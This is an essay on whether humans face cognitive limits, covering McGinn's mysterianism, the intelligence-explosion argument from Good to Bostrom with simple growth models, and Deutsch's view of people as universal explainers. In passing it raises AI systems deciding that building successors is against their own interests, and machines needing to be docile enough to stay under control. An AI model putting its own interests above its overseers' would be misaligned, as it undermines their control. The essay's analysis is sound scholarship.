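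This argument treats the two ways separately, although researchers can combine them. When a surgeon stimulates part of a patient's brain and the patient describes what she feels, the data include a physical event and a report of an experience. McGinn could reply that this shows only which experiences go with which brain events, not why. But he can no longer say that nothing in the data requires an explanation of consciousness.

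In 1993 McGinn suggested that people might be unable to form the right theory because they understand things by breaking them into parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine. He called this "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings", or CALM. For example, anyone who knows how water molecules attract and slide past one another can see why water flows. Linguists explain sentences by words and rules for combining them, and geometers build complex figures from points and lines. McGinn traced this way of thinking to language, which combines separate words endlessly, and to the senses, which locate things in space.

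He thinks the method fails for consciousness. A sensation does not seem to be made of neurons the way a sentence is made of words. A scientist could list every neuron and signal involved in a pain and still not see why the activity hurts. If people can understand only what they can put together from parts, and consciousness does not arise that way, they cannot understand how it arises.

McGinn's other evidence is the history of philosophy. He thinks philosophers keep moving between the same four responses to consciousness: reducing it to something physical, accepting it as a brute fact, explaining it by something supernatural, or denying that it exists. He finds the same pattern in debates about free will, the self, meaning and knowledge, and he predicts that little will have changed in a million years. He presents this as a hypothesis that no single experiment could confirm or refute.

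McGinn also describes the mind as a set of specialised faculties, like the blades of a Swiss army knife, and suggests that none of them suits philosophy. The philosopher Diana Pérez replies that his arguments from this picture are inconclusive. McGinn concedes that a person might slowly learn, by general reasoning, a language that the language faculty could not handle. A mind poorly suited to a question may therefore still be able to answer it, but take much longer.

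### Four predicaments

Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of using "understanding" both for having an accurate theory and for grasping a theory intuitively. Since either can occur without the other, people can be in four predicaments:

| Can people reach the true theory? | What can they grasp intuitively? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The true theory | The Earth goes round the Sun |
| Yes | Not the true theory | Quantum mechanics, perhaps |
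| No | A false theory | What McGinn thinks of those who claim to have explained consciousness |
| No | Not the true theory, even if someone gave it to them | What Vlerick and Boudry take to be McGinn's view of consciousness |

McGinn writes that people's heads spin "in theoretical disarray" when they think about consciousness. Vlerick and Boudry reply that this bewilderment shows at most that people would find the true theory hard to grasp. People might still discover it, test it and use it. Vlerick and Boudry also suspect that the question may be faulty. Scientists could never find out how an immortal soul enters the body, they argue, because nothing of the kind happens, and people's intuitive ideas about consciousness may be mistaken in a similar way.

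The criticism works well against the passages about bewilderment but less well against the 1989 paper, where McGinn argues that neither introspection nor brain research could give people the concept of P. That is a claim about what people can discover. He also considers the possibility that people already have the explanation and merely find it unsatisfying. He rejects it because he thinks our bewilderment would end if God gave us P, but he offers little support for this beyond his own intuition. At another important step, he invites readers to imagine a visible feature of the brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail. Vlerick and Boudry are right here, because people have often failed to imagine something that scientists later found.

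Boudry and colleagues similarly complain that Chomsky overlooks the possibility that science might advance beyond what people can comprehend. But he describes such a case in his 2014 lecture. Isaac Newton's theory implied that the Sun pulls on the Earth across empty space. Newton himself thought such action at a distance absurd, but his theory worked. Chomsky says that scientists gradually gave up trying to make the world itself intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it. He adds that even if people can't comprehend free action, they might find an intelligible theory of it. This position is much weaker than McGinn's, and it allows that scientists could make progress on the questions Chomsky calls mysteries.

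### Quantum mechanics as a test case

Boudry and colleagues test these claims on quantum mechanics, which physicists use successfully although one of them, Richard Feynman, said that nobody understands it. Much of the difficulty comes from the probability amplitude, a quantity with no counterpart in everyday life. An amplitude can be positive, negative or a complex number (one involving the square root of −1). Physicists add the amplitudes for the different ways something can happen, then square the size of the total to get a probability.

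Suppose a particle can reach a detector by two routes, each with an amplitude of ½. If only one route is open, the particle arrives with probability (½)² = ¼. If both are open, the probability is (½ + ½)² = 1. A small change in the length of one route can turn its amplitude into −½. With both routes open, the probability is then (½ − ½)² = 0, so opening the second route prevents the particle from reaching a detector it could reach with only one open. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to picture anything that behaves this way.

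This is a problem for anyone who treats bewilderment as a sign of closure. If people are closed to the quantum world, then closure doesn't stop them from finding an accurate theory, and they might find one of consciousness too. Otherwise, bewilderment is only weak evidence of closure elsewhere.

Boudry and colleagues find it curious that mysterians have not explored quantum mechanics as an example. McGinn does mention it briefly in a note to his 1993 book, where he writes that quantum physics is problematic in some respects because people can't interpret it as parts combining under laws. The note weakens his case, because physicists have found a very successful theory of something that, by his own account, doesn't fit the way people think. His conjecture may therefore describe what people find intuitive, but it doesn't seem to describe the limit of what they can discover.

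Physicists can also become more comfortable with quantum mechanics, because some of its strangeness disappears when they compare it with familiar things. Heisenberg's limit on how precisely anyone can know both a particle's position and its momentum follows largely from the behaviour of ordinary waves. A very short burst of sound has no definite pitch, because the wave is too short to show how often it repeats. For any wave, Δx Δk ≥ ½, where Δx is the spread in position and Δk is the spread in k, the number of waves per unit of length multiplied by 2π. Quantum mechanics adds the rule that a particle's momentum p equals ħk, where ħ is a constant of nature. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by ħ gives Heisenberg's formula, Δx Δp ≥ ħ/2.

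Experts use many such comparisons, and they can often tell that an answer is wrong before they know why. Boudry and colleagues admit that even experienced physicists may never fully understand the theory, but think it is enough that physicists keep improving, since this suggests that any limit on intuitive understanding is soft.

### Who has to prove what

Boudry and colleagues think it is far from modest to claim that people will never solve a particular problem, though mysterians often present their view as modest. To know this about consciousness, McGinn would have to know what consciousness is, how the human mind works and why the two don't match. His own theory implies that he cannot know what consciousness is. He would also have to know that no possible combination of tools could help. In a 1991 review, Dennett complained that McGinn didn't even look at the concepts scientists of the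 mind were already using.

In 1993 Colin McGinn compared trying to solve philosophical problems to trying to "leap unaided to the moon". In 1994 he wrote that our minds may be to philosophical truth what our bodies are to flying, and he mocked people who think they could fly if only they flapped their arms in the right way. People can't do either with their bodies alone, but they have flown in aeroplanes and reached the Moon in a rocket. McGinn allowed in 1993 that philosophical truths might come within reach through "intellectual prostheses" or substantial changes to the brain. But by 2000, according to the website Closer To Truth, he was calling the link between mind and brain an ultimate mystery that human intelligence would never unravel.

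However, the challenge is somewhat unfair, because defenders of closure could never meet it even if they were right. Nobody could examine every tool that people might ever invent. Chomsky also sees no contradiction in humans studying the limits of their own understanding. Psychologists might find out which kinds of concept people can form, much as they found out which mazes rats can learn. They could gather evidence that people are badly equipped to answer a question without knowing the answer themselves.

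Optimists would find it just as hard to prove their case. To rule out closure in general, they would have to show that tools could bring every true theory within human reach, including theories about things nobody has thought to ask about. Past success can't show this, because people would never notice a question they couldn't form. Vlerick and Boudry accept that their refutation of McGinn's argument for closure doesn't show that the human mind is open to everything. People can therefore reasonably suspect that some truths are beyond them, but they have no good reason to give up on any question they can name.

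### Whether machines would have the same limits

Fodor's argument applies to machines as much as to people, because a computer is also a finite system with a structure of its own. But a machine with a different structure might have different limits. It could then have some thoughts that people cannot, even if it could not have every thought.

McGinn's argument depends on how a mind forms its concepts. He distinguishes questions that no possible mind could answer from questions closed only to some minds, as arithmetic is closed to armadillos. A larger brain would not help people explain consciousness, he says, if they still formed their concepts of the world through perception and introspection. He can just about imagine a mind that thinks about brains and experiences without relying on perception or introspection, as people think about numbers. Such a mind might find the problem easy. In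 1994 he added that a brain might have to be made of something other than neurons to solve it.

His argument therefore doesn't rule out a machine that could explain consciousness, although he would not be surprised if no mind could. Being made of silicon would not be enough for a machine to do this, because one that took all its ideas about consciousness from human writing might inherit the limits of human concepts.

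## The argument that machines could think beyond us, 1951 to 2014

In *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester, Alan Turing described how a machine might learn from experience and improve its abilities. Such machines would not die, he said, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes his conclusion that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Turing's reasons concern capacity, specifically time and numbers, and don't show that a machine would reach ideas that people could not.

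In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. People would never need to invent anything else, he wrote, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

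By Good's definition, the machine is a better designer than any human, but an intelligence explosion doesn't necessarily follow. Each generation might improve on the last by a smaller amount, until the improvements are too small to matter.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the term "singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) compared this arrival with the appearance of human thought. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can test plans in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected an equally large change when machines ran such tests faster still, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

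He also described how it might not happen. A minority of researchers suspected that a single neuron computes far more than most people believed, in which case the hardware of 1992 might have been ten billion times too weak. Chips might then become too complex for engineers to design before any machine could take over the work, and hardware progress would level off.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers, who had proposed the extended mind with Andy Clark, turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument so that critics would have to specify which step they rejected. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are roughly these:

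1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

If all three premises are true, superintelligence will be developed. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" within decades. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

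Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops humans or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Chalmers allowed for nuclear war and other disasters, shortages of energy or money, unwillingness to go on, and deliberate prevention. AI+ systems might also decide that creating successors was against their own interests. He thought unwillingness and prevention were the most likely defeaters. Vinge had argued that a ban would only ensure that someone else developed the technology first.

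Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Some philosophers object that a machine could behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers replies that a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them. He accepts that his case would fail if a non-physical process that nobody could reproduce helped control the brain.

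The step from AI to AI+ in Chalmers's argument requires an "extendible method", a way of making AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not obviously extendible because, he says, having better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Simulating a brain isn't either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. But programmers can nearly always improve a program, and people who make an AI by machine learning can improve the learning algorithm or train the AI for longer.

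The premise is less secure than it looks, because Chalmers's definition includes the claim that improving the method produces more intelligence. A method might improve up to human level and then stall. For example, a system that learned only by imitating human writing might slow down once it matched the best writers, because it would have nothing better to imitate. Where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, developers can avoid this by rewarding the system for being right rather than for resembling a person.

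For the last premise, Chalmers needs what he calls a proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations follow.

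Chalmers thinks diminishing returns of this kind may be the most serious obstacle within the argument. He replies that small differences in ability can have large effects. His example is Turing, who was not vastly more intelligent than an average person but helped to design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The example gives Turing's intelligence too much credit, because he also had training, colleagues and centuries of mathematics behind him, and Alonzo Church and Emil Post independently reached results equivalent to some of his in 1936.

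Critics also doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. Chalmers answers that the argument needs only one ability that helps to increase itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and the ones people care about. A machine that kept getting better at programming but not at biology could still cause an explosion in biological ability if it could write programs that were better at biology.

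### Bostrom's hardware comparison

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints his list of ten advantages of digital minds over brains. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Nerve fibres carry signals at no more than 120 metres a second, while computers can send them at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second.

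Signal speed limits how large a mind can be if its parts have to work closely together. If a signal had to cross the mind and return within a hundredth of a second, a brain could be at most 60 centimetres across, but a machine whose signals travelled at the speed of light could be up to 1,500 kilometres across.

Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient* derives the same ratio of ten million differently. The fastest signal from one neuron to another takes about a millisecond, so the brain can perform at most about a thousand basic operations in sequence per second. Its operations are also imprecise, because biological noise makes most quantities in the nervous system vary by a few per cent. A computer using 32 bits can distinguish more than 4 billion values.

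The brain does an enormous number of things at once, so these ratios do not mean that a machine would think ten million times as fast as a person. Multiplying 10¹⁴ synapses by 100 signals a second gives a crude estimate of 10¹⁶ operations a second. A single processor performing 2 billion operations a second would need about 58 days to do as many operations as the brain does in one second. In the 1960s, Good expected computers to have roughly a million-fold advantage in pulse speed, but thought an ultraintelligent machine would still have to be "ultraparallel". Engineers have since built ultraparallel machines in data centres by linking thousands of chips, each able to perform around 10¹⁵ simple operations a second.

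The other advantages Bostrom describes may matter just as much. Like Griffiths, he points out that engineers can copy a trained program. If a billion copies stored what they learned in a common format, they could pool it every hour. Researchers can also change one part of a program, see what happens and undo the change, which they can seldom do with a living brain.

The hardware figures are sound. They show that if someone builds a machine that thinks as well as a person, faster and more numerous versions could follow soon after, but they do not show that anyone can build such a machine.

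### Whether humans are near the minimum

Bostrom also argued that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) likewise call human intelligence the lowest level at which a species can form a civilisation, since no species less intelligent than humans has done so. The reasoning is that intelligence rose slowly over millions of years, so if civilisation began soon after a species became intelligent enough for it, that species had little time to become much more intelligent.

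The archaeological record fits this only loosely. The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. It then appeared independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years, which is hard to explain by a sudden rise in intelligence. A more stable climate after the last ice age and denser populations are likelier causes. If so, people had been intelligent enough to farm for some time before conditions allowed it. Even so, 300,000 years, or about 12,000 generations, is short compared with the millions of years over which the human brain evolved, so humans may be somewhat above the minimum but are unlikely to be far above it.

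All this comes from a single case, because nobody has another civilisation to examine. The argument also gives only the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, and the highest possible intelligence could in principle lie just above the human level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to such an upper bound. The limits on the brain's size, energy and signal speed strengthen his case, because they explain why evolution might have stopped here without implying that machines would have to stop here too.

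### A simple model of growth

Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short statement with the same title as his later book, called human brain power arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If machines supply the brain power, the pace depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next. Let I be the ability of AI systems to do AI research, with I = 1 at the start, and suppose that it grows at the rate

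dI/dt = cIᵏ.

The constant c sets the initial pace, and k describes how strongly growth depends on the ability already reached. Dividing by I gives the proportional rate of growth, cIᵏ⁻¹. When k is below 1, this rate falls as I rises. When k is 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. When k is above 1, the rate rises with I.

The equation is easy to solve in particular cases. For k = ½, the square root of I rises steadily, so I = (1 + ct/2)². For k = 1, I = eᶜᵗ. For k = 2, it is 1/I that falls steadily, so I = 1/(1 − ct), which becomes infinite when t = 1/c. If ability initially grows at 10 per cent a year, so that c = 0.1, the three cases look like this:

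| k | First doubling | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 187 years | 620 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 69 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 3.6 days | just under 10 years |

Ten doublings make a system about a thousand times as able. A real system would run out of energy and materials before it became infinitely able, so the model must fail before then. Growth can be gradual even when k is above 1, because the model takes 1/((k − 1)c) years to reach infinity, which is a century if k is 1.1 and c is 0.1. Machines can also surpass people without an explosion, because I keeps growing even when k is ½.

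Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a case with k = 2 in 1996. He supposed that computing speed doubles for every two years its designers work. If the designers are programs running on those computers, they work faster after each doubling, so the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, and all of them finish within four years. One factor of I comes from ordinary exponential growth and the other from the faster designers. Yudkowsky no longer endorses the argument, but it shows that a "singularity" can result from speed alone, without any designer having cleverer thoughts than before.

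### What determines k

The value of k depends on whether research gets harder faster than the system gets better at it. Suppose the research a system does in a year rises as Iᵃ, while the research needed for each further 1 per cent gain rises as Iᵇ. The proportional rate of growth then varies as Iᵃ⁻ᵇ, so k = 1 + a − b. If doubling the system's ability doubles both the research it does and the research needed for the next gain, k is 1.

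Research does tend to get harder. A physicist commenting on *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, gave the example of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments after its discovery were simple and won a Nobel Prize. A few years later, a publishable experiment might require stacking perfect sheets of graphene and another material, attaching wires at exact points and then destroying the surface underneath.

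The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured a similar trend in computer chips in 2020. Doubling chip density every two years took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. This is weaker evidence against an explosion than it may seem, because density doubled about 21 times over the same period, which makes b only about 0.2. If the research done by AI systems rose in proportion to chip density, a would be 1 and k would be 1.8. In practice a would probably be lower, because faster chips do not speed up factory construction or slow experiments to the same degree.

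In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) looks for evidence in human evolution. By his rough count, our ancestors took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and another 1.8 million to get to *Homo sapiens*. He sees no sign that each improvement to the brain took ten times as long as the last.

He supports this with a result from population genetics. A new mutation that gives its bearer a small advantage s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a population of N individuals, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance and takes about 875 generations. With an advantage of only 0.3 per cent, the chance is 0.6 per cent and the time about 8,750 generations. If improvements to the brain had brought sharply smaller advantages, brain evolution would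 have nearly stopped.

This suggests that building better brains did not become drastically harder on the way to human level, but it is weaker evidence about what happens beyond that level. Natural selection rewards survival and mating, so someone slightly cleverer than her rivals may have many more children without being much better at research. Yudkowsky acknowledges this problem but thinks the evidence still makes diminishing returns unlikely.

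He also distinguishes the size of each gain from the time it takes to produce the next one. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The radiation doubled every two minutes because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that were released late. Without that delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory is like the reactor with its delayed neutrons, while one that can rewrite its own software may complete a round of improvement in hours. At a compounding gain of 0.1 per cent an hour, its ability would grow more than 6,000-fold in a year.

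Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion rather than a "fizzle", in which exponentially more computing yields only steady gains, or a "combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. He attributes roughly this last view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the world economy would double at intervals of between a month and a year. In 2013, both Hanson's critics and his supporters had to argue from history, because no AI was yet doing much AI research.

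In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported an early case of AI improving the training of AI. AlphaEvolve, a system that uses the company's Gemini language models to write and refine programs, sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. AI companies have since come to rely on their own systems for programming and experiments, so Good's loop now exists, though people still take part in it.

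Estimating k takes more than evidence that the loop works. Researchers would need to see whether each round of improvement made the next one larger while staff, money and chips stayed the same. All three have grown rapidly alongside AI's abilities, so fast progress could come from bigger budgets or from AI's own help. Speeding up one part of the work may also help less than it seems. If programming takes half of a team's time, an AI that does it instantly only doubles the team's pace. The evidence therefore supports a positive value of a, but it does not yet show whether a is greater than b.

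### Faster, or different in kind

Even a very high k would not determine what kind of thinking the machine does. Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity". At a million times human speed, such a mind would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. To contrast this with "strong superhumanity", he asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

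Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at tasks they can divide. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and much better, so it can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot.

Bostrom's figures for neurons and nerve fibres support the idea of a speed superintelligence, and his points about copying and shared memory support the idea of a collective one. These arguments would all apply even to a machine that thought exactly as people do. Chalmers doesn't count speed as intelligence, so his third premise requires better thinking, though not necessarily a different kind of thinking. Anyone arguing that machines could think in a different kind of way must show that some thoughts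 are beyond human reach and that a machine with a different design could reach them.

Bostrom's best support for the claim about design is the example of human vision. Recognising a face takes a huge amount of computation but feels effortless because the brain has specialised machinery for it, whereas textbook geometry feels hard because people rely on slow, general-purpose reasoning. A machine could have specialised machinery for engineering or programming, and a working memory large enough to grasp at once relationships that people can only calculate step by step. It might find a tesseract as easy to picture as a cube. It would then comprehend something people cannot, though they could still work out the tesseract's properties by calculation.

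Bostrom thinks the three forms can ultimately do the same things, because each could create the others. A fast enough mind, for example, could design a better one. But Vinge's fast dog could presumably never design a human mind, so Bostrom must assume that human-level minds have passed some threshold that dogs have not. His view has some support, since evolution produced minds without understanding anything, and engineers train AI systems whose inner workings they cannot fully explain. People could therefore create a machine that has thoughts they could never have, if they can set up the right process and recognise when it is working.

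The same threshold can also count against a difference in kind. Unlike a dog, a person with enough paper and time could carry out every step of a superintelligent program. At one operation a second, a person would need about 300 million years to work through what a machine performing 10¹⁶ operations a second does in one second. Whether such a machine differs from us in kind or only in speed depends on whether being able to follow its steps in principle counts as being able to think its thoughts.

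## The objection that human understanding has no ceiling, 1997 to 2026

The physicist David Deutsch, who pioneered the theory of quantum computers, believes that humans have crossed a threshold that dogs have not, and that there is no further threshold for a machine to cross. On his view, an AI could think faster than a person or remember more, but it could not understand anything that people could not in principle understand.

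In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch asked whether one person could understand everything that anyone understands. Nobody can learn every known fact, but he argued that nobody needs to, because one deep theory can replace many shallow ones. A medieval master builder relied on many rules of thumb, each good for a particular kind of wall or arch, whereas a modern engineer can work out from a few general principles whether an entirely new kind of building will stand. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch went further and called people "universal explainers", able to understand anything that has an explanation.

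Deutsch holds that a good explanation is hard to vary. The ancient Greeks attributed winter to the grief of the goddess Demeter, but a different god with a different motive would have explained it equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis also explains winter, but its details cannot be swapped in this way. If the axis tilts, the northern and southern hemispheres must have winter at opposite times of year, as they do.

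### From computing to explaining

Deutsch has set out his argument in podcast interviews, including Patel's *David Deutsch* and Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. It starts from the universal computer, which Turing first described. In the 1980s Deutsch extended this idea to quantum computers, and he concludes that a universal computer can perform any computation that any physical object can. A brain is a physical object, so some program would make a computer think as a person does. Deutsch calls such a program artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

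People can also act as universal machines. In Sana's 2025 podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch points out that a person can imitate Turing's machine by mental arithmetic, so people have at least its power. He adds that no model of computation is more powerful than Turing's, so people and machines can carry out the same computations and differ only in speed and memory. Deutsch thinks people can increase both, because they can use whatever technology makes the machine fast.

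Deutsch's last step is to extend the argument from computing to understanding. If an AGI had a concept that people could not form because it required a part that human brains lack, he argues, that part would itself be a computer that receives and sends signals. Engineers could build a device that sent the same signals and connect it to a human brain, so that the person could form the concept. He says the same about someone born without whatever part of the brain love requires.

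### Where the argument needs more

The claim about computing rests on mathematics, but that does not establish the claim about understanding. Deutsch told Pinker that the chip in a washing machine is a universal computer, yet that chip understands nothing. Pinker objected that a universal machine is a long way from one that can talk, drive and change a baby. Deutsch agreed, and said the main thing missing was knowledge. Someone could program the machine to do all this, but they would first have to know how.

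Deutsch treats an ape's brain as universal hardware too. He told Patel that a human mind could probably be transferred into an ape by changing the ape's neurons. On his account, people differ from apes mainly in the program their brains run, and "universal explainer" describes that program. But he also says that nobody yet understands, even in principle, how such a program works, so it is hard to be confident that the program has no limits.

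Deutsch supports the claim partly by pointing to other systems that became universal in one jump. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger. Ten digits whose value depends on their position can express every whole number, so no later system could express more of them. Deutsch thinks human explanation made a similar jump, which would leave no level above ours. Mathematicians can prove that the ten digits cover every whole number, but nobody has a comparable proof about explanation.

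Learning provably has no universal method, at least in one simple setting, even though universal computers exist. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963. In this setting, a program reads a string of 0s and 1s and predicts each digit before it appears. An opponent with a copy of the program can work out every prediction and write the other digit. If the program first guesses 0 and then always expects the last digit to repeat, the opponent writes 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A better program would spot this pattern, but the opponent could construct another string to defeat it. Every such string follows a rule that a computer can carry out, so some other program would predict it perfectly.

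Deutsch could reply that predicting is different from understanding. He told Patel that if the laws of physics contained a function nobody could compute, physicists could still call it f(x) and study its properties. They would predict less well, but they could understand the law. Similarly, a person could realise that the string always contradicts her guesses without ever guessing it correctly. This reply is fair, but it assumes that she would think of the right explanation, and the dispute is about whether people always can.

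Deutsch presents his view as a philosophical theory, not a proof, and told Patel that no experiment could falsify it. He argues that every proposed limit on understanding is a bad explanation. Anyone can say that a problem is beyond us, just as anyone can say that a robot replaced Patel a minute ago, so Deutsch asks for a reason why the problem cannot be solved. He told Sana that believing in a realm closed to human understanding is like believing that gods live on Mount Olympus. This is a good answer to people who declare a particular question closed, but a weaker one to Fodor, who gave a general reason to expect limits in any finite mind without saying where they are.

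### One second of a machine's work

A single data-centre chip performs about 10¹⁵ steps a second. A person with pencil and paper, doing one step a second without sleep, would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of the chip's work. At one line per step and 40 lines per sheet, the paper would make a stack about 2.5 million kilometres high, more than six times the distance to the Moon. Reproducing an hour of the chip's work would take about 114 billion years, or eight times the age of the universe.

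A person with 32 million years and enough paper could finish the calculation, so it is still possible in principle, whereas no amount of time would produce a method for telling whether any given program will stop. Deutsch thinks nobody can understand what universality is without separating these two kinds of limit. He also accepts that a task being possible in principle does not mean people will ever do it. He told Patel that people could not solve many travelling salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a set of cities, within the age of the universe.

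Even someone who finished the calculation might not understand it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who understands no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. A person could likewise carry out every step of a program that understood some new theory and learn nothing about the theory. Deutsch told Sana about a milder case, Grover's algorithm, which lets a quantum computer search a list of N items in about √N steps. He said he can work through it line by line and prove that it works, but has no intuition of why it does. Simulation by hand therefore shows that people can compute what a machine computes, but not whether they can understand it.

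A better reply for Deutsch is that people rarely understand anything by following every step. He told Pinker that nobody can explain Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo by tracing atoms, even if one atom's movement years earlier led to it. Historians explain it by strategy, guns and numbers of soldiers. Similarly, a page of explanation might tell someone all they need to know about 10¹⁵ steps. But this works only if a short explanation exists, and some short mathematical statements have only enormously long proofs. When one of Sana's interviewers asked how a small brain could cope with so much complexity, Deutsch answered that pencil and paper, or a computer, solves that problem.

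### Chimpanzees and the human brain

The astronomer Martin Rees has compared people to chimpanzees, which cannot understand quantum theory. He suggests there may be "aspects of reality that are beyond the capacity of our brains". The science journalist John Horgan defended Rees in *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, a Scientific American review of *The Beginning of Infinity*. Like Pinker, Horgan argues that natural selection designed people to reproduce, not to understand everything.

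Deutsch agrees that the ability to explain did not evolve for science. He told Sana that it evolved because it helped people learn from one another. An ape can copy a simple movement, but copying a complex action requires working out what the action is for. Early humans could do this, and for hundreds of thousands of years they used the ability for little else. But an ability can be more general than the purpose it evolved for, just as the chip in a washing machine can do much more than control the wash. This answers Horgan's argument, though it shows only that evolution could have produced a universal explainer by accident.

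Horgan's other evidence is that most physicists cannot make sense of quantum mechanics. Deutsch says he can. He accepts the many-worlds interpretation, in which a particle takes every path open to it, each in a different universe. Horgan asks whether an explanation that almost nobody else finds compelling is really an explanation. He exaggerates how isolated Deutsch is, since many-worlds has a substantial minority following. But after a century of using the theory, physicists still do not agree on what it means.

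Another objection is that people may be stuck with ways of thinking they were born with, because nobody can erase a brain and load a new program. Deutsch told Patel that genes may supply part of a person's starting program, but that the person can still change it. If the obstacle is in the brain's hardware, engineers could add the missing part. Even then, much of what Rees said would still hold, because he was writing about the brains people have now, and someone who needs an artificial brain part to grasp a theory cannot grasp it until she gets one.

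Patel also asked why, if everyone is a universal explainer, more than a fifth of American adults in one survey could not total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch blamed what these people had learned and wanted to learn, and thought that hardware could be the cause only if they had brain damage or lacked memory or speed. Patel replied that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, which suggests that genes matter. Deutsch said that a correlation does not explain anything, and that parents may be responding to some inherited trait that nobody has identified. He is right that the correlation alone doesn't show how genes affect the scores. But he doesn't need to dispute that genes matter, since a slow computer is still universal. If some people do learn much more slowly for genetic reasons, they may not live long enough to understand quantum computing, even if nothing rules it out in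 principle.

### Adding memory and speed

Strictly speaking, a universal machine has unlimited memory, which no person or computer has. Deutsch told Pinker that an ordinary computer behaves exactly like a universal one until it runs out of memory. Patel suggested that the universe might contain only a finite amount of matter for building more memory. Deutsch replied that theories of cosmology change about every ten years, and that such a limit would come from the universe, not from human hardware. The limit would also apply to machines.

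Speeding up a person's thinking is harder than Deutsch suggests. He told Sana that a very fast AGI is just an AGI with a fast computer, and that a human can have a fast computer too. But a faster computer makes an AGI think faster because the AGI runs on it. A person with a faster computer gets answers sooner, but still reads and considers them at the same speed, because she thinks with neurons. In TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), the interviewer mentioned an estimate that people process 50 bits per second. Deutsch thought the true figure was higher, because the brain does some things in parallel, but agreed that it was far below a billion. To keep up with a fast AGI, people would have to move some of their thinking onto faster hardware, which nobody has done yet.

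### What Deutsch says about today's AI

Deutsch admires current AI systems but considers them almost the opposite of AGI. He told TNO that an AI has to obey its program, while an AGI would have to give answers that nobody could specify in advance. He said that a world chess champion can write a book about how he won, but the program that beats him cannot. When the interviewer mentioned that AI had discovered new antibiotics, Deutsch replied that the AI had probably matched the properties of chemicals with those of bacteria and had not explained anything.

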